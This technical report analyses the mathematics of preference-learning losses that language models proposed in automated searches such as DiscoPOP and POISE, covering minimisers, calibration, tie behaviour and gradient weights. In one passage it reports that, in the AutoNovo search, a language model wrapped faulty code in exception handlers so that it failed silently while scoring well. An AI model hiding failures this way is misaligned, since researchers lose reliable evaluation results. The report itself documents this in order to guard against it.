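# Checking the mathematical properties of AI-proposed loss functions before training

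## Preference losses and how language models propose them

A loss function assigns a number to a model's output on a training example, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that number. The choice of loss function therefore affects what the model learns. Researchers have usually written loss functions by hand, with some argument about what a model that minimises them would do. In the last few years, they have also begun using language models to write them. A program prompts a language model for the code of a new loss, trains a second model with it, measures that model's performance, and returns the result to the language model with a request for another loss.

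A candidate loss is one that a language model or a search program has proposed but nobody has yet trained with. Finding out how well it works requires a training run, but finding where it is smallest or which way its gradient points takes far less work, because those properties follow from the formula.

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full record of a search in which a language model proposed preference losses. It includes the prompts, the code of the best losses and the log of a run. Preference losses train a chat model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Many reduce to a function of a single number, which makes them easy to examine on paper.

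### The margin and the DPO loss

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two responses and a rater's verdict. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. A frozen copy of that starting model, the reference policy π_ref, serves as the fixed point against which to measure change. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model seen as a probability distribution over responses; π is the policy in training.)

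The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, fit a reward model to the preference pairs, and then train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to where it began. The objective in that last stage is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

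Here r is the reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Lu and colleagues quote the solution of the objective above as a known result and go straight to the loss. The algebra in between, supplied here, is short. For a single prompt, define

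π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Substituting this for r turns the objective into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π_opt itself. The rearranged equation then expresses the reward through the optimal policy. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

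r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β·[log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

The margin, ρ, is the expression in square brackets with π_opt replaced by the policy being trained. It measures, in natural-log units, how much more that policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. The scaled margin is u = βρ.

What remains is a link between rewards and verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts the probability that a rater prefers y_w at e^(r_w)/(e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)). That equals σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The reward difference is u, so the model gives the observed verdict probability σ(u), and maximum likelihood means minimising

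−log σ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)).

The DPO loss for a pair of responses is −log σ(β × margin), where the margin is the chosen response's change in log-probability from the reference policy minus the rejected response's change. Suppose the trained model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 where the reference policy gave −42, and gives the rejected response −50 where the reference gave −49. The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β = 0.05, the scaled margin is 0.15 and the loss is 0.621. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

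### Other losses of the same form

The derivation uses the Bradley–Terry assumption only at the end, and one can replace it. Lu and colleagues credit Tang and colleagues (2024) with the general method, which is to take any function f of one real number and minimise the average of f(βρ) over the preference pairs. The logistic function gives DPO. A hinge, borrowed from support vector machines, gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), and a square gives identity preference optimization (IPO). The exponential is a fourth natural choice, and several losses that language models later proposed include it.

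| Shape | Method | f(u) | Slope in ρ | Slope at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | log(1 + e^(−u)) | −β/(1 + e^u) | −β/2 |
| Hinge | SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | −β for u < 1, zero for u > 1 | −β |
| Squared | IPO | (u − 1)² | 2β(u − 1) | −2β |
| Exponential | component of later losses | e^(−u) | −β·e^(−u) | −β |

The slopes in the table were calculated for this report from the published formulas. Each slope is the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin ρ, so the chain rule introduces a factor of β. The sign of the slope matters more than its size. Gradient descent changes the parameters by a small multiple of −(slope) × (gradient of ρ), so a negative slope raises the margin, as a preference loss is meant to do, and a positive slope lowers it. A positive slope can be deliberate. The squared loss has one beyond u = 1, where it pulls back margins that have grown past the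 target. All four losses have a negative slope at ρ = 0, where all training begins.

The constants in a loss's formula and its code can differ, even for established methods. The textbook form of IPO is (u − 1)² with u = βρ, while the code that Lu and colleagues used computes (ρ − 1/(2β))². At β = 0.05, the textbook form is smallest at a margin of 20 and the code's version at a margin of 10. Up to a constant factor, the code's version is the textbook form with β doubled, since (2βρ − 1)² = 4β²(ρ − 1/(2β))². Anyone comparing losses at the same β has to know which version is running.

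Some well-known preference methods fall outside the family. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label for each response, SimPO drops the reference policy, and ORPO combines preference learning with ordinary fine-tuning.

### The DiscoPOP search of 2024

Lu and colleagues named their project DiscoPOP, for discovered preference optimization. The search ran as a conversation with GPT-4, now several generations old, which proposed the loss functions. It is best read as an early example whose records are open.

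The system prompt gave GPT-4 the role of a machine-learning researcher testing loss functions. GPT-4 had to reply with a thought, a name and the Python code of a loss, each in its own field. The code had to accept four inputs, the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response under the trained model and under the reference policy. In the prompt, β was 0.05, and the function could contain extra constants. GPT-4 was also encouraged to borrow from the literature on binary classification losses and told that it would receive a "fitness" after each attempt. The first user message listed four known losses with their code and fitness: logistic (7.8875), hinge (7.88125), IPO (7.84) and a pairwise version of KTO (about 7.60).

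GPT-4 proposed a candidate loss. A program extracted the code and ran a unit test that checked properties such as the shape of the output. If the test failed, no training took place, and GPT-4 received the error message with a request for another loss.

Each candidate that passed was then used in a real training run. The run started from a version of Gemma 7B, Google's open model with 7 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on instructions, and trained it on a public set of roughly 7,000 preference pairs. Every run updated all the parameters for two passes over the data with the same learning rate and β, so only the loss changed. One run took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or four GPU-hours. The published settings imply 128 pairs per update (two per processor, eight processors, eight accumulation steps), so a run has only about 110 updates, which leaves little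 time to recover if the loss initially moves the model in the wrong direction.

The trained model then answered the 80 multi-turn questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 also served as the judge, grading each answer out of 10. The average grade was the fitness. This measure is coarse. Each question has two graded answers, which makes 160 grades in total, so changing one grade by one point moves the average by 0.00625. That is exactly the difference between the scores of the logistic and hinge losses in the opening message.

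Finally, the program sent GPT-4 only the run's fitness, without the learning curve or the margins the model had reached, and asked for the next loss. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses this way. Each took four GPU-hours of training, for a total of about 400 GPU-hours, not including grading.

They catalogued seven of the discovered losses and singled out one, the log-ratio modulated loss or LRML, largely for its results on held-out tasks. (They also gave this loss the name DiscoPOP.) Its formula is

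LRML(u) = (1 − σ(u/τ))·log(1 + e^(−u)) + σ(u/τ)·e^(−u), with τ = 0.05.

This loss blends the logistic and exponential losses, with weights that depend on the margin. Each has weight one half at u = 0. The logistic loss has more weight when the margin is negative and less when it is positive. The exponential weight rises quickly, from 12% at u = −0.1 to 88% at u = 0.1, which correspond to margins of −2 and 2 when β = 0.05. The version above matches the code, but two other printings of the formula in the paper contain sign errors.

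GPT-4's original code also differs in that it computes the weight as σ(ρ), without β. This made no difference during the search, because u/τ equals ρ when β and τ are both 0.05. At any other β the two versions are different functions, and Lu and colleagues rewrote the loss with τ so that its shape in u would stay fixed as β changes.

The other six losses in the catalogue are AQL, AQFL and DBAQL (three "adaptive quantile" losses), CELL (combined exponential and logistic), PADLL (performance adaptive decay logistic) and PFL (policy focused). All six reweight or mix the logistic, hinge and exponential losses in the table above.

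### From preference losses to reinforcement learning

Much of the later work moved from preference pairs to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the function being designed is a policy objective. The closest successor to DiscoPOP in that line is POISE, which Xia, Zhang and colleagues published in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (March 2026). POISE started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training models to reason.

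Methods of this type weight each sampled response by its advantage, meaning how much better it did than the policy does on average from the same position. Earlier algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimate that average with a second neural network, the critic. GRPO, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain, replaces the critic with a comparison inside a group. The model writes G responses to the same prompt, they earn rewards r_1 to r_G, and response i gets the advantage

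A_i = (r_i − μ)/s,

where μ is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation, with a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, with a clipping rule and a KL penalty to limit the change.

In an example worked out for this report, G is 8, the value in POISE, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If one response is correct, μ is 0.125 and s is 0.331, so the correct response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing through its advantages. This problem can be found before any training, and several of the variants in POISE are designed to fix it.

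The POISE loop keeps an archive of every algorithm with its code, scores, training curves and a written diagnosis. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafts several modifications of a promising entry, and a screening stage ranks the drafts on logical consistency, feasibility, novelty and expected improvement. The system implements the top one, compares the code with the stated design, and repairs mismatches within a fixed number of attempts. After these checks, it trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 5,000 competition-style problems using eight A100s, and tests the trained model on six mathematics benchmarks.

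Xia and colleagues evaluated 64 algorithms, GRPO and 63 descendants, and the best raised the weighted score from 47.8 to 52.5. The first limitation they list is the resources needed to train every candidate end to end. Their screening and code comparison save training runs and go well beyond DiscoPOP's unit test. But as described, these steps check whether a proposal is plausible and whether the code is faithful to it, so a faithful implementation of a formula with its minimum in the wrong place would pass both.

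### Searches in 2026

Researchers across machine learning now use the same loop. *EvoMU* (2026) applies it to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. A language model writes the unlearning loss, and the system tests it by training a small set of add-on weights instead of the whole network. An open model with 4 billion parameters was enough to propose the losses, so this no longer requires a frontier model. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the AlphaEvolve system, which instructs Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite game-playing algorithms to improve their fitness.

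*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest figures on the computing time needed to evaluate candidates. The system evolves five parts of standard reinforcement-learning programs for simulated robots, driving and simple control tasks, including the policy objective and the critic's loss. It improved on its starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. Fully evaluating 230 candidates would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, or nearly six per candidate. Li and colleagues cut the total to about 87 by giving every candidate a short run and fully training only the few that did well. Even with full training, results could vary widely with the random seed. On one robot task, the same evolved program achieved returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three different seeds, so a search that tried only the first would have discarded it.

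The quality of the proposals depends on the model and the date. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) set agents 140 research tasks, including designing a pretraining loss and an advantage estimate for reasoning models. The agents available in May 2026 were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and were better at tuning methods than at inventing them. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) had three open models write single components, such as a loss or an optimiser, from an empty file. The best model produced a working solution in 71% of attempts. Most failures came from syntax errors or code that assumed data of a fixed shape.

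A test run exposes those errors within seconds. Errors in code that runs are harder to see, and a good score does not rule them out. *AutoNovo* (2026) reports a search for DNA and RNA design programs in which several high-scoring programs contained dead controls, stale gradients or comments that contradicted the code. The language model had also wrapped faulty code in exception handlers, so the code failed silently. The researchers therefore added a source-code check that gives the worst possible score to any program containing such a handler.

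### Why check before training

The plainest argument for checking a loss function before training is that the check is fast. Evaluating a formula and its derivative at a few thousand margins takes seconds on a laptop, while a DiscoPOP run takes four GPU-hours and a full evaluation in RLDiscover takes nearly six. Goldie and colleagues suggest another way to save runs, by training a judge model to predict which algorithms are worth running, but they expect existing models to judge novel algorithms poorly. The sign of a loss function's slope can be calculated directly from its formula, without a judge model.

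Training is the test that counts, and a strict filter might discard an odd loss that works. For example, LRML is not convex, so a rule that admitted only convex losses would have rejected it. This is a reason to choose carefully which properties to require and which only to report. The check is still useful when a search trains with an odd loss, because it shows where the oddity lies.

The other argument is that a broken candidate wastes a run and its score can also mislead the search. The language model learns about its earlier ideas mainly from their scores, which affect what it proposes next. When Lu and colleagues withheld the fitness scores from the model in a smaller experiment on image classification, it produced worse losses and fewer improvements from one generation to the next. A low score alone does not show whether the idea or its implementation was bad. *EvoRank* (2026), a study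 of evolved ranking systems, advises teams to return rejection messages that the model can learn from.

For example, in the DiscoPOP log, GPT-4 proposed label smoothing, a common technique that discourages overconfidence by replacing a target of 1 with a slightly lower value, such as 0.9. The unit test rejected the first version because its output had the wrong shape. The second version passed, and the model trained with it scored 6.425, well over a point lower than with the DPO loss.

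The fault is in the code, which averages two cross-entropy terms in the same scaled margin, one with a target of 0.9 and one with a target of 0 (a smoothing constant of 0.05 is multiplied by zero). Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the average is a single cross-entropy with a target of 0.45. It is smallest where σ(u) = 0.45, which is at u = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20, or a margin of about −4. (This is the report's own calculation; Lu and colleagues do not comment on the error.) The loss therefore trained the model to favour the rejected response more than the reference policy did. GPT-4 noted that the implementation had not worked as intended, but it also wrote that "label smoothing may not align well with the objective of RLHF", and its next proposal replaced the technique with a different idea.

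## Whether the loss is smallest where it should be

The label-smoothed loss went wrong because its lowest point sat at a negative margin. Finding a loss's lowest point can mean three calculations, and a candidate loss can pass one and fail the next. The first finds the margin at which f(βρ) is smallest for a single pair with a single verdict. The second finds the margin that minimizes the average loss over the verdicts of raters who disagree about the pair. The third finds the policy that minimizes the loss over many pairs at once, because a single policy cannot always give each pair its own best margin.

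The four standard losses differ in where they are smallest for a single verdict. The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as the margin u grows and never reach a minimum. The hinge loss reaches zero at u = 1 and stays there as u increases, while the squared loss has its minimum at u = 1. All four are lowest on the chosen response's side, which is the most we can require based on one verdict.

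### When raters disagree

Suppose a fraction η of raters prefer response A to response B, and let u be the scaled margin in A's favour. A verdict for A costs f(u) and a verdict for B costs f(−u), so the average loss on the pair is

C(u) = η·f(u) + (1 − η)·f(−u).

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, studied this quantity for binary classification, where a label of +1 or −1 corresponds to the verdict. They call a loss calibrated if, whenever η differs from one half, restricting u to zero or the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable average loss. For preferences, this means the minimiser must favour the response that most raters prefer.

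The slope of the logistic loss is σ(u) − 1, so the slope of C is σ(u) − η. This is zero when σ(u) = η, so the minimiser is the log-odds, u = log(η/(1 − η)). For the exponential loss, the slope of C is −η·e^(−u) + (1 − η)·e^u. This is zero when e^(2u) = η/(1 − η), so the minimiser is half the log-odds. For the hinge loss, C is the straight line 1 − (2η − 1)u between u = −1 and u = 1. If η is above one half, C falls until u = 1 and then rises, so the minimiser is 1 no matter how far η is above one half. For the squared loss, the minimiser is 2η − 1.

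| Loss | Minimiser for η > ½ | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.41 | 1.39 | none |
| Exponential | ½·log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.20 | 0.69 | none |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | any u ≥ 1 |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |

All four losses are calibrated. A convex loss meets the condition of Bartlett and colleagues exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. This is enough because the slope of C at zero is (2η − 1)·f′(0). If f′(0) is negative and most raters prefer A, C is still falling at u = 0, so a convex C has its minimum to the right of zero.

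The requirement that the loss be differentiable is easy to overlook. Suppose a language model proposes to punish mistakes harder by doubling the slope of the DPO loss wherever the margin is negative, which gives log(1 + e^(−u)) for u ≥ 0 and 2·log(1 + e^(−u)) − log 2 for u < 0. This loss is continuous, convex and decreasing everywhere, but its slope is −1 just left of zero and −½ just right of it. As u moves right from zero, C therefore changes at the rate −η/2 + (1 − η), or 1 − 1.5η, which is positive for any majority below two thirds. If 60% of raters prefer A, the minimiser stays at zero, where the model favours neither response more than the reference policy does.

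Real training runs stop short of the minimum loss, so it is useful to know how much accuracy this can sacrifice. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the classical theory to DPO in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They measure accuracy as the share of verdicts for which the policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference policy. For the logistic loss, this accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best possible, where excess loss is the average loss minus the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach. An excess of 0.02 therefore limits the shortfall to 20 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0002 limits it to 2. This guarantee is loose, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that a loss that is not calibrated has no such guarantee.

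### Proper losses

Properness is a stricter property than calibration because it concerns the minimiser's value, not only which side of zero it is on. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, under which a loss on probability forecasts is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. The log-loss behind DPO is strictly proper.

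A link function converts a margin u into a probability forecast. With σ(u) as the link, the logistic minimiser gives η exactly. The exponential minimiser for an 80% majority is 0.69, but σ(0.69) is only 0.67, so a developer must double u before applying σ to get the right probability. The hinge minimiser is 1 for majorities of both 51% and 99%, so no link can recover η from it. This matters if a developer later uses margins to estimate how confident raters were, but not if only the margin's sign has to be correct.

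Zhou and colleagues use proper losses to widen the choice of preference losses far beyond DPO's. In their main theorem, they start with any function that strictly decreases as the margin grows and any strictly increasing link, and construct a strictly proper loss that has the function as one of its parts. The function need not be convex, but it must be monotonic, which rules out IPO's squared loss because that loss rises again once the margin passes its target.

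Monotonicity does not guarantee calibration, however. A proper loss for a yes-or-no question has two parts, one for each answer, and the theorem constructs the second to match the first. Preference training applies the same f to both verdicts, so the matching part never enters C(u). For example, the loss with the doubled slope is strictly decreasing everywhere, which meets the theorem's condition, but its minimiser stays at zero even with a 60% majority. A search that screened candidates for monotonicity would still have to test them for calibration.

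### Unanimous verdicts

When every rater prefers A to B, η = 1 and the log-odds are infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base their objection to DPO on this case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The optimal policy gives B zero probability at every value of β, so β, which is supposed to keep the model near the reference policy, has no effect on the optimum.

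Unanimous labels are also much more common than unanimous preferences among people. If 80% of raters prefer A and three raters chosen at random label the pair, all three agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). With one label per pair, as in several public datasets, every pair looks unanimous.

IPO addresses this problem in DPO by giving the margin a finite target, 1/(2β), so β keeps its influence. In the IPO paper's simplest example, the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of one half, and raters always prefer the first. IPO's optimal policy gives the first response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases. The paper also reports experiments with small three-response policies, trained for 18,000 steps on one verdict per pair. DPO ended with all its probability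 on the winning response at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

Ordinary RLHF has the same infinite optimum in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is less affected than DPO in practice because developers regularise the reward model, a protection that DPO lacks. The regularised model never reaches the infinite rewards that would best fit unanimous data.

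Later theorists have drawn different conclusions. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, confirm that with one label per pair, the minimisers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy. They attribute trained models' continued resemblance to the reference policy to early stopping, weight decay and other limits on training. They also prove that under such limits DPO and RLHF can reach different policies, so DPO's derivation from the RLHF objective no longer explains its results. Zhou and colleagues object to the remedy instead, warning that non-monotonic losses can cause problems in optimisation. The squared loss they do accept is truncated so that it is flat beyond its target, which means it stops raising the margin there but does not reduce a margin that has grown too large.

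Screening should require a candidate's minimiser to be on the correct side, but only report whether it is finite. Requiring a finite minimiser would reject DPO, the best of the four opening losses in the DiscoPOP search. In runs as short as those, an infinite minimiser mostly sets the direction in which the margins move. It becomes a bigger concern in long runs, because the loss keeps pushing the margins in that direction without limit.

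### Two attempts at label smoothing

Some losses in the DiscoPOP log fail much more basic tests. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own, based on the code that Lu and colleagues published.

GPT-4 wrote two versions of a label-smoothing loss. With p = σ(u), the first version adds the cross-entropy of u with a target of 0.9 to 0.05 times the cross-entropy of −u with a target of zero. The slopes of these terms in u are p − 0.9 and −0.05·(1 − p), which sum to 1.05p − 0.95. The loss is therefore smallest at p ≈ 0.905, which is a margin of 45 when β is 0.05. The margin has the correct sign, and p is close to the 0.9 that label smoothing should give.

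The code's output had the wrong shape only because the code averaged over the batch at the end, and deleting the average would have fixed it. But GPT-4 also rewrote the second term, replacing −u with u and dropping the weight of 0.05. Together, those two changes moved the minimum to the negative margin already described, at p = 0.45.

Either change alone would have been harmless, as the other two combinations show:

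| Input to the second term | Weight of the second term | p at the minimum | Margin at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −u (first version) | 0.05 | 0.905 | 45 |
| −u | 1 | 0.95 | 59 |
| u | 0.05 | 0.857 | 36 |
| u (second version) | 1 | 0.45 | −4 |

A reviewer who found only one of the two changes might reasonably have accepted it. Locating the minimum reveals their combined effect without anyone having to read the code.

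The second version is still wrong when raters disagree. For a cross-entropy with target t, setting the slope of C to zero gives p = tη + (1 − t)(1 − η). With t = 0.9 and an 80% majority (η = 0.8), p is 0.74, slightly below the majority's share. With t = 0.45, p is 0.47 for the same majority and falls to 0.45 when raters are unanimous, so the model's estimate moves further from the raters' label as more of them agree.

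### A loss that starts at its minimum

Near the end of the log, GPT-4 proposed tying the loss to the policy's certainty. The code for this "certainty-scaled" loss computes a logistic loss on β·(log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)), without the reference policy. It then multiplies the result by the average of the absolute changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities since the start of training.

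Both factors are non-negative, so their product cannot fall below zero. Both changes are zero at the reference policy, where training starts, so the loss begins at zero, its global minimum. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, but PyTorch, which the search used, sets the derivative to zero there, so the first gradient is also exactly zero. If rounding errors separate the two models slightly, gradient descent moves the trained model back towards the reference policy.

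The loss also approaches zero at very large margins, but only after rising to a peak. Take a pair to which the reference policy gives equal log-probabilities, and suppose training raises the chosen response's log-probability by d and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The loss is then d·log(1 + e^(−2βd)). With β = 0.05, it rises from zero to a peak of about 3.2 at a margin (2d) of 23, then falls. Gradient descent moves toward lower loss, so it has no tendency to cross this peak from the starting point.

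The model trained with this loss scored 7.331, which does not look odd next to the 7.519 from an adaptive-margin loss earlier in the same run. But if training left the model almost where it began, 7.331 is roughly the score of a model with no preference training, and we can learn almost nothing from it about whether certainty is a useful signal. A plot of loss against margin would not have revealed the problem either, because this loss depends on the two log-probability changes separately. The check has to use all four inputs and compare the loss at the reference policy with its values elsewhere.

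### Tied pairs

When raters split evenly, the natural minimiser is a margin of zero, which leaves the reference policy's preference unchanged. The logistic, exponential and squared losses are smallest there on average. The average hinge loss is constant from −1 to 1, so zero is only one of its many minimisers. Calibration does not cover this case because its definition excludes η = ½.

LRML fails the test. Its weight σ(u/τ) changes so fast that for u above about 0.2, the loss on A's side is almost purely exponential and the loss on B's side almost purely logistic. Twice the average loss is then close to

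e^(−u) + log(1 + e^u).

Its slope is −e^(−u) + e^u/(1 + e^u), which is zero when e^(2u) = 1 + e^u. This gives e^u = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, so u ≈ 0.48, and by symmetry there is another minimiser at −0.48. Since σ(0.48) is about 0.62, the loss is smallest when the model implies a 62/38 preference that no group of raters holds. The average loss is 0.847 at zero and 0.790 at these two points. Zero is a local maximum, so a tied pair tends to move away from zero in whichever direction training happens to nudge it. At β = 0.05, the minimisers are margins of about ±9.6.

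LRML also exaggerates real majorities. At η = 0.6, the same approximation puts the lowest point at u = 0.78, which implies a majority of 69% instead of 60%. That point is on the correct side, but there is a second, shallower minimum on the wrong side, at about u = −0.25, where training could leave a pair.

PADLL, another loss from the catalogue, splits ties for a simpler reason. It multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 when the margin is zero or positive and by 0.45 when it is negative. For a tied pair with u above zero, the slope of C is proportional to −2(1 − p) + p, so the minimum is at p = 2/3, which implies a 67/33 preference. There is a matching minimum for u below zero. Halving the loss on negative margins therefore creates a preference even when raters are evenly split. In the earlier example, doubling the slope there suppressed preferences that raters did have.

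It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Lu and colleagues found that LRML and PADLL were the two discovered losses that did consistently well on held-out tasks, so a loss can split ties and still produce good results. When each pair has one label, the training data contains no exact ties, only similar pairs with opposite labels, and how far a model treats these as the same pair depends on how it generalises. The test is useful for flagging a loss, and perhaps for prompting a check of the trained model for arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, but failing it would be a poor reason to reject the loss.

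### From margins to a policy

Even a perfect minimiser for every pair does not guarantee that the trained model will favour the chosen responses, because the margin measures change from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −45, and training brings the margin to 10. The accuracy measure of Wills and colleagues now counts the verdict as correct, but the model is still e^5, or about 148, times more likely to write the rejected response. Both responses can also become less likely while their ratio improves, which shifts probability to text that no rater saw.

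A policy also cannot choose its margins freely, however large its network. Each margin is the difference between two responses' scores, so for any three responses the margins from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit this pattern if and only if they follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the size of any mismatch helps determine how closely DPO can approach the lowest possible loss.

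The clearest case is a cycle in which 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. By symmetry the best scores are all equal, so every margin is zero and the average logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693. A predictor that fitted each pair separately would reach 0.611. Scores can also fail to fit preferences that form a consistent ranking. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires 94% to prefer A to C, but the real share may well differ. Calibration cannot fix either problem, because it concerns each pair separately. A search may therefore be unable to remove some of the remaining loss on real data if every candidate is built on the margin.

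Hu and colleagues examine which policy minimises the loss when the preferences do follow Bradley–Terry. If raters favour three responses in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first beats the second two times in three. The formula for the optimal policy from the DPO derivation then makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref × (its proportion)^(1/β). With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the probabilities match the raters' proportions. At β = 0.5 they are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At β = 0.05 the first response is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as the second. In their experiment with these proportions and a tiny β, DPO and IPO both ended with all the probability on the first response. Lowering β to weaken the pull of the reference policy therefore won't give a developer answers that vary in proportion to what people like.

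A related theorem covers a wide family of losses, including DPO and IPO, in which the loss falls to a single low point or keeps falling in one direction. If minimising such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy was poor, it must worsen the policy on prompts where the reference policy already matched the raters. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. If π_ref already matches the raters at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and β is 1, the optimal policy is proportional to the squares of those numbers, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so minimising the loss moves the policy away from the raters' preferences.

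Their alternative, TYPO, does not use the margin. It adds log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)), which contains no reference policy, to a separate penalty for moving away from π_ref. The first term is smallest when the policy matches the raters' proportions, so a reference policy that already matches them minimises both terms. Most of the support for TYPO comes from proofs and small simulations. LRML falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Hu and colleagues excluded losses with more than one minimum as nonsensical, and for a single verdict LRML has a local minimum at a margin of about −2.4 and also falls towards zero at large positive margins.

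## Gradients and values at the start of training and at extreme margins

The slope of a loss describes what each update does. In a run of about 110 updates, it matters at least as much as the minimum, which describes where training would end if it ran long enough. Checking slopes and values also reveals faults that have little to do with the minimum: a first step in the wrong direction, pairs that receive no gradient, and formulas that overflow. Unless the text credits a source, the calculations on DiscoPOP losses in this section are this report's own and use the code that Lu and colleagues published.

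### The weight on each pair

Because the reference policy is frozen, each pair changes the parameters in proportion to

β·(−f′(u))·[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and it is the same for every loss of this form. The choice of f affects the gradient only through −f′(u), which weights the pair in the batch. *P²-DPO* (2026) derives this weight for DPO as σ(−u), the probability that the model currently assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

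| Loss | u = −10 | u = −0.5 | u = 0 | u = 0.5 | u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.00005 |
| Exponential | 22,026 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.00005 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared, (u − 1)² | 22 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −18 |
| LRML | 1 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.61 | 0.00005 |

At β = 0.05, the columns correspond to margins of −200, −10, 0, 10 and 200. A positive weight raises the margin, and a negative weight lowers it.

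The right-hand column covers pairs the model has already learned. The logistic and exponential losses give these pairs almost no gradient and the hinge gives them none, so the update comes almost entirely from other pairs. The squared loss pulls a pair at u = 10 back with nine times the weight of a new pair, so in a batch with a few very large margins, much of the gradient goes toward reducing them.

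The left-hand column is harder to judge because it covers both correctly labelled pairs that the model still gets wrong and mislabelled pairs, where the model has learned the true preference from similar examples and so disagrees with the label. A loss that depends only on u has to give both kinds the same weight at the same u. With the exponential loss, a single pair at u = −10 in a batch of 128 has about 170 times the combined weight of 127 new pairs. With the logistic loss, it has only twice the weight of one new pair.

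### Is a large weight on misranked pairs useful?

A low margin also does not measure how much better the chosen response is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In the first, the better answer has a reward 10 higher, and the model barely favours it. In the second, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the model's log-probabilities favour the worse answer by 50. With a scale of 0.05, the logistic loss gives the pairs weights of 0.50 and 0.92, so the trivial pair gets nearly twice the weight of the important one. The ratio is 3.5 for the squared loss, about 12 for the exponential loss and 1 for the hinge loss (all three calculated for this report).

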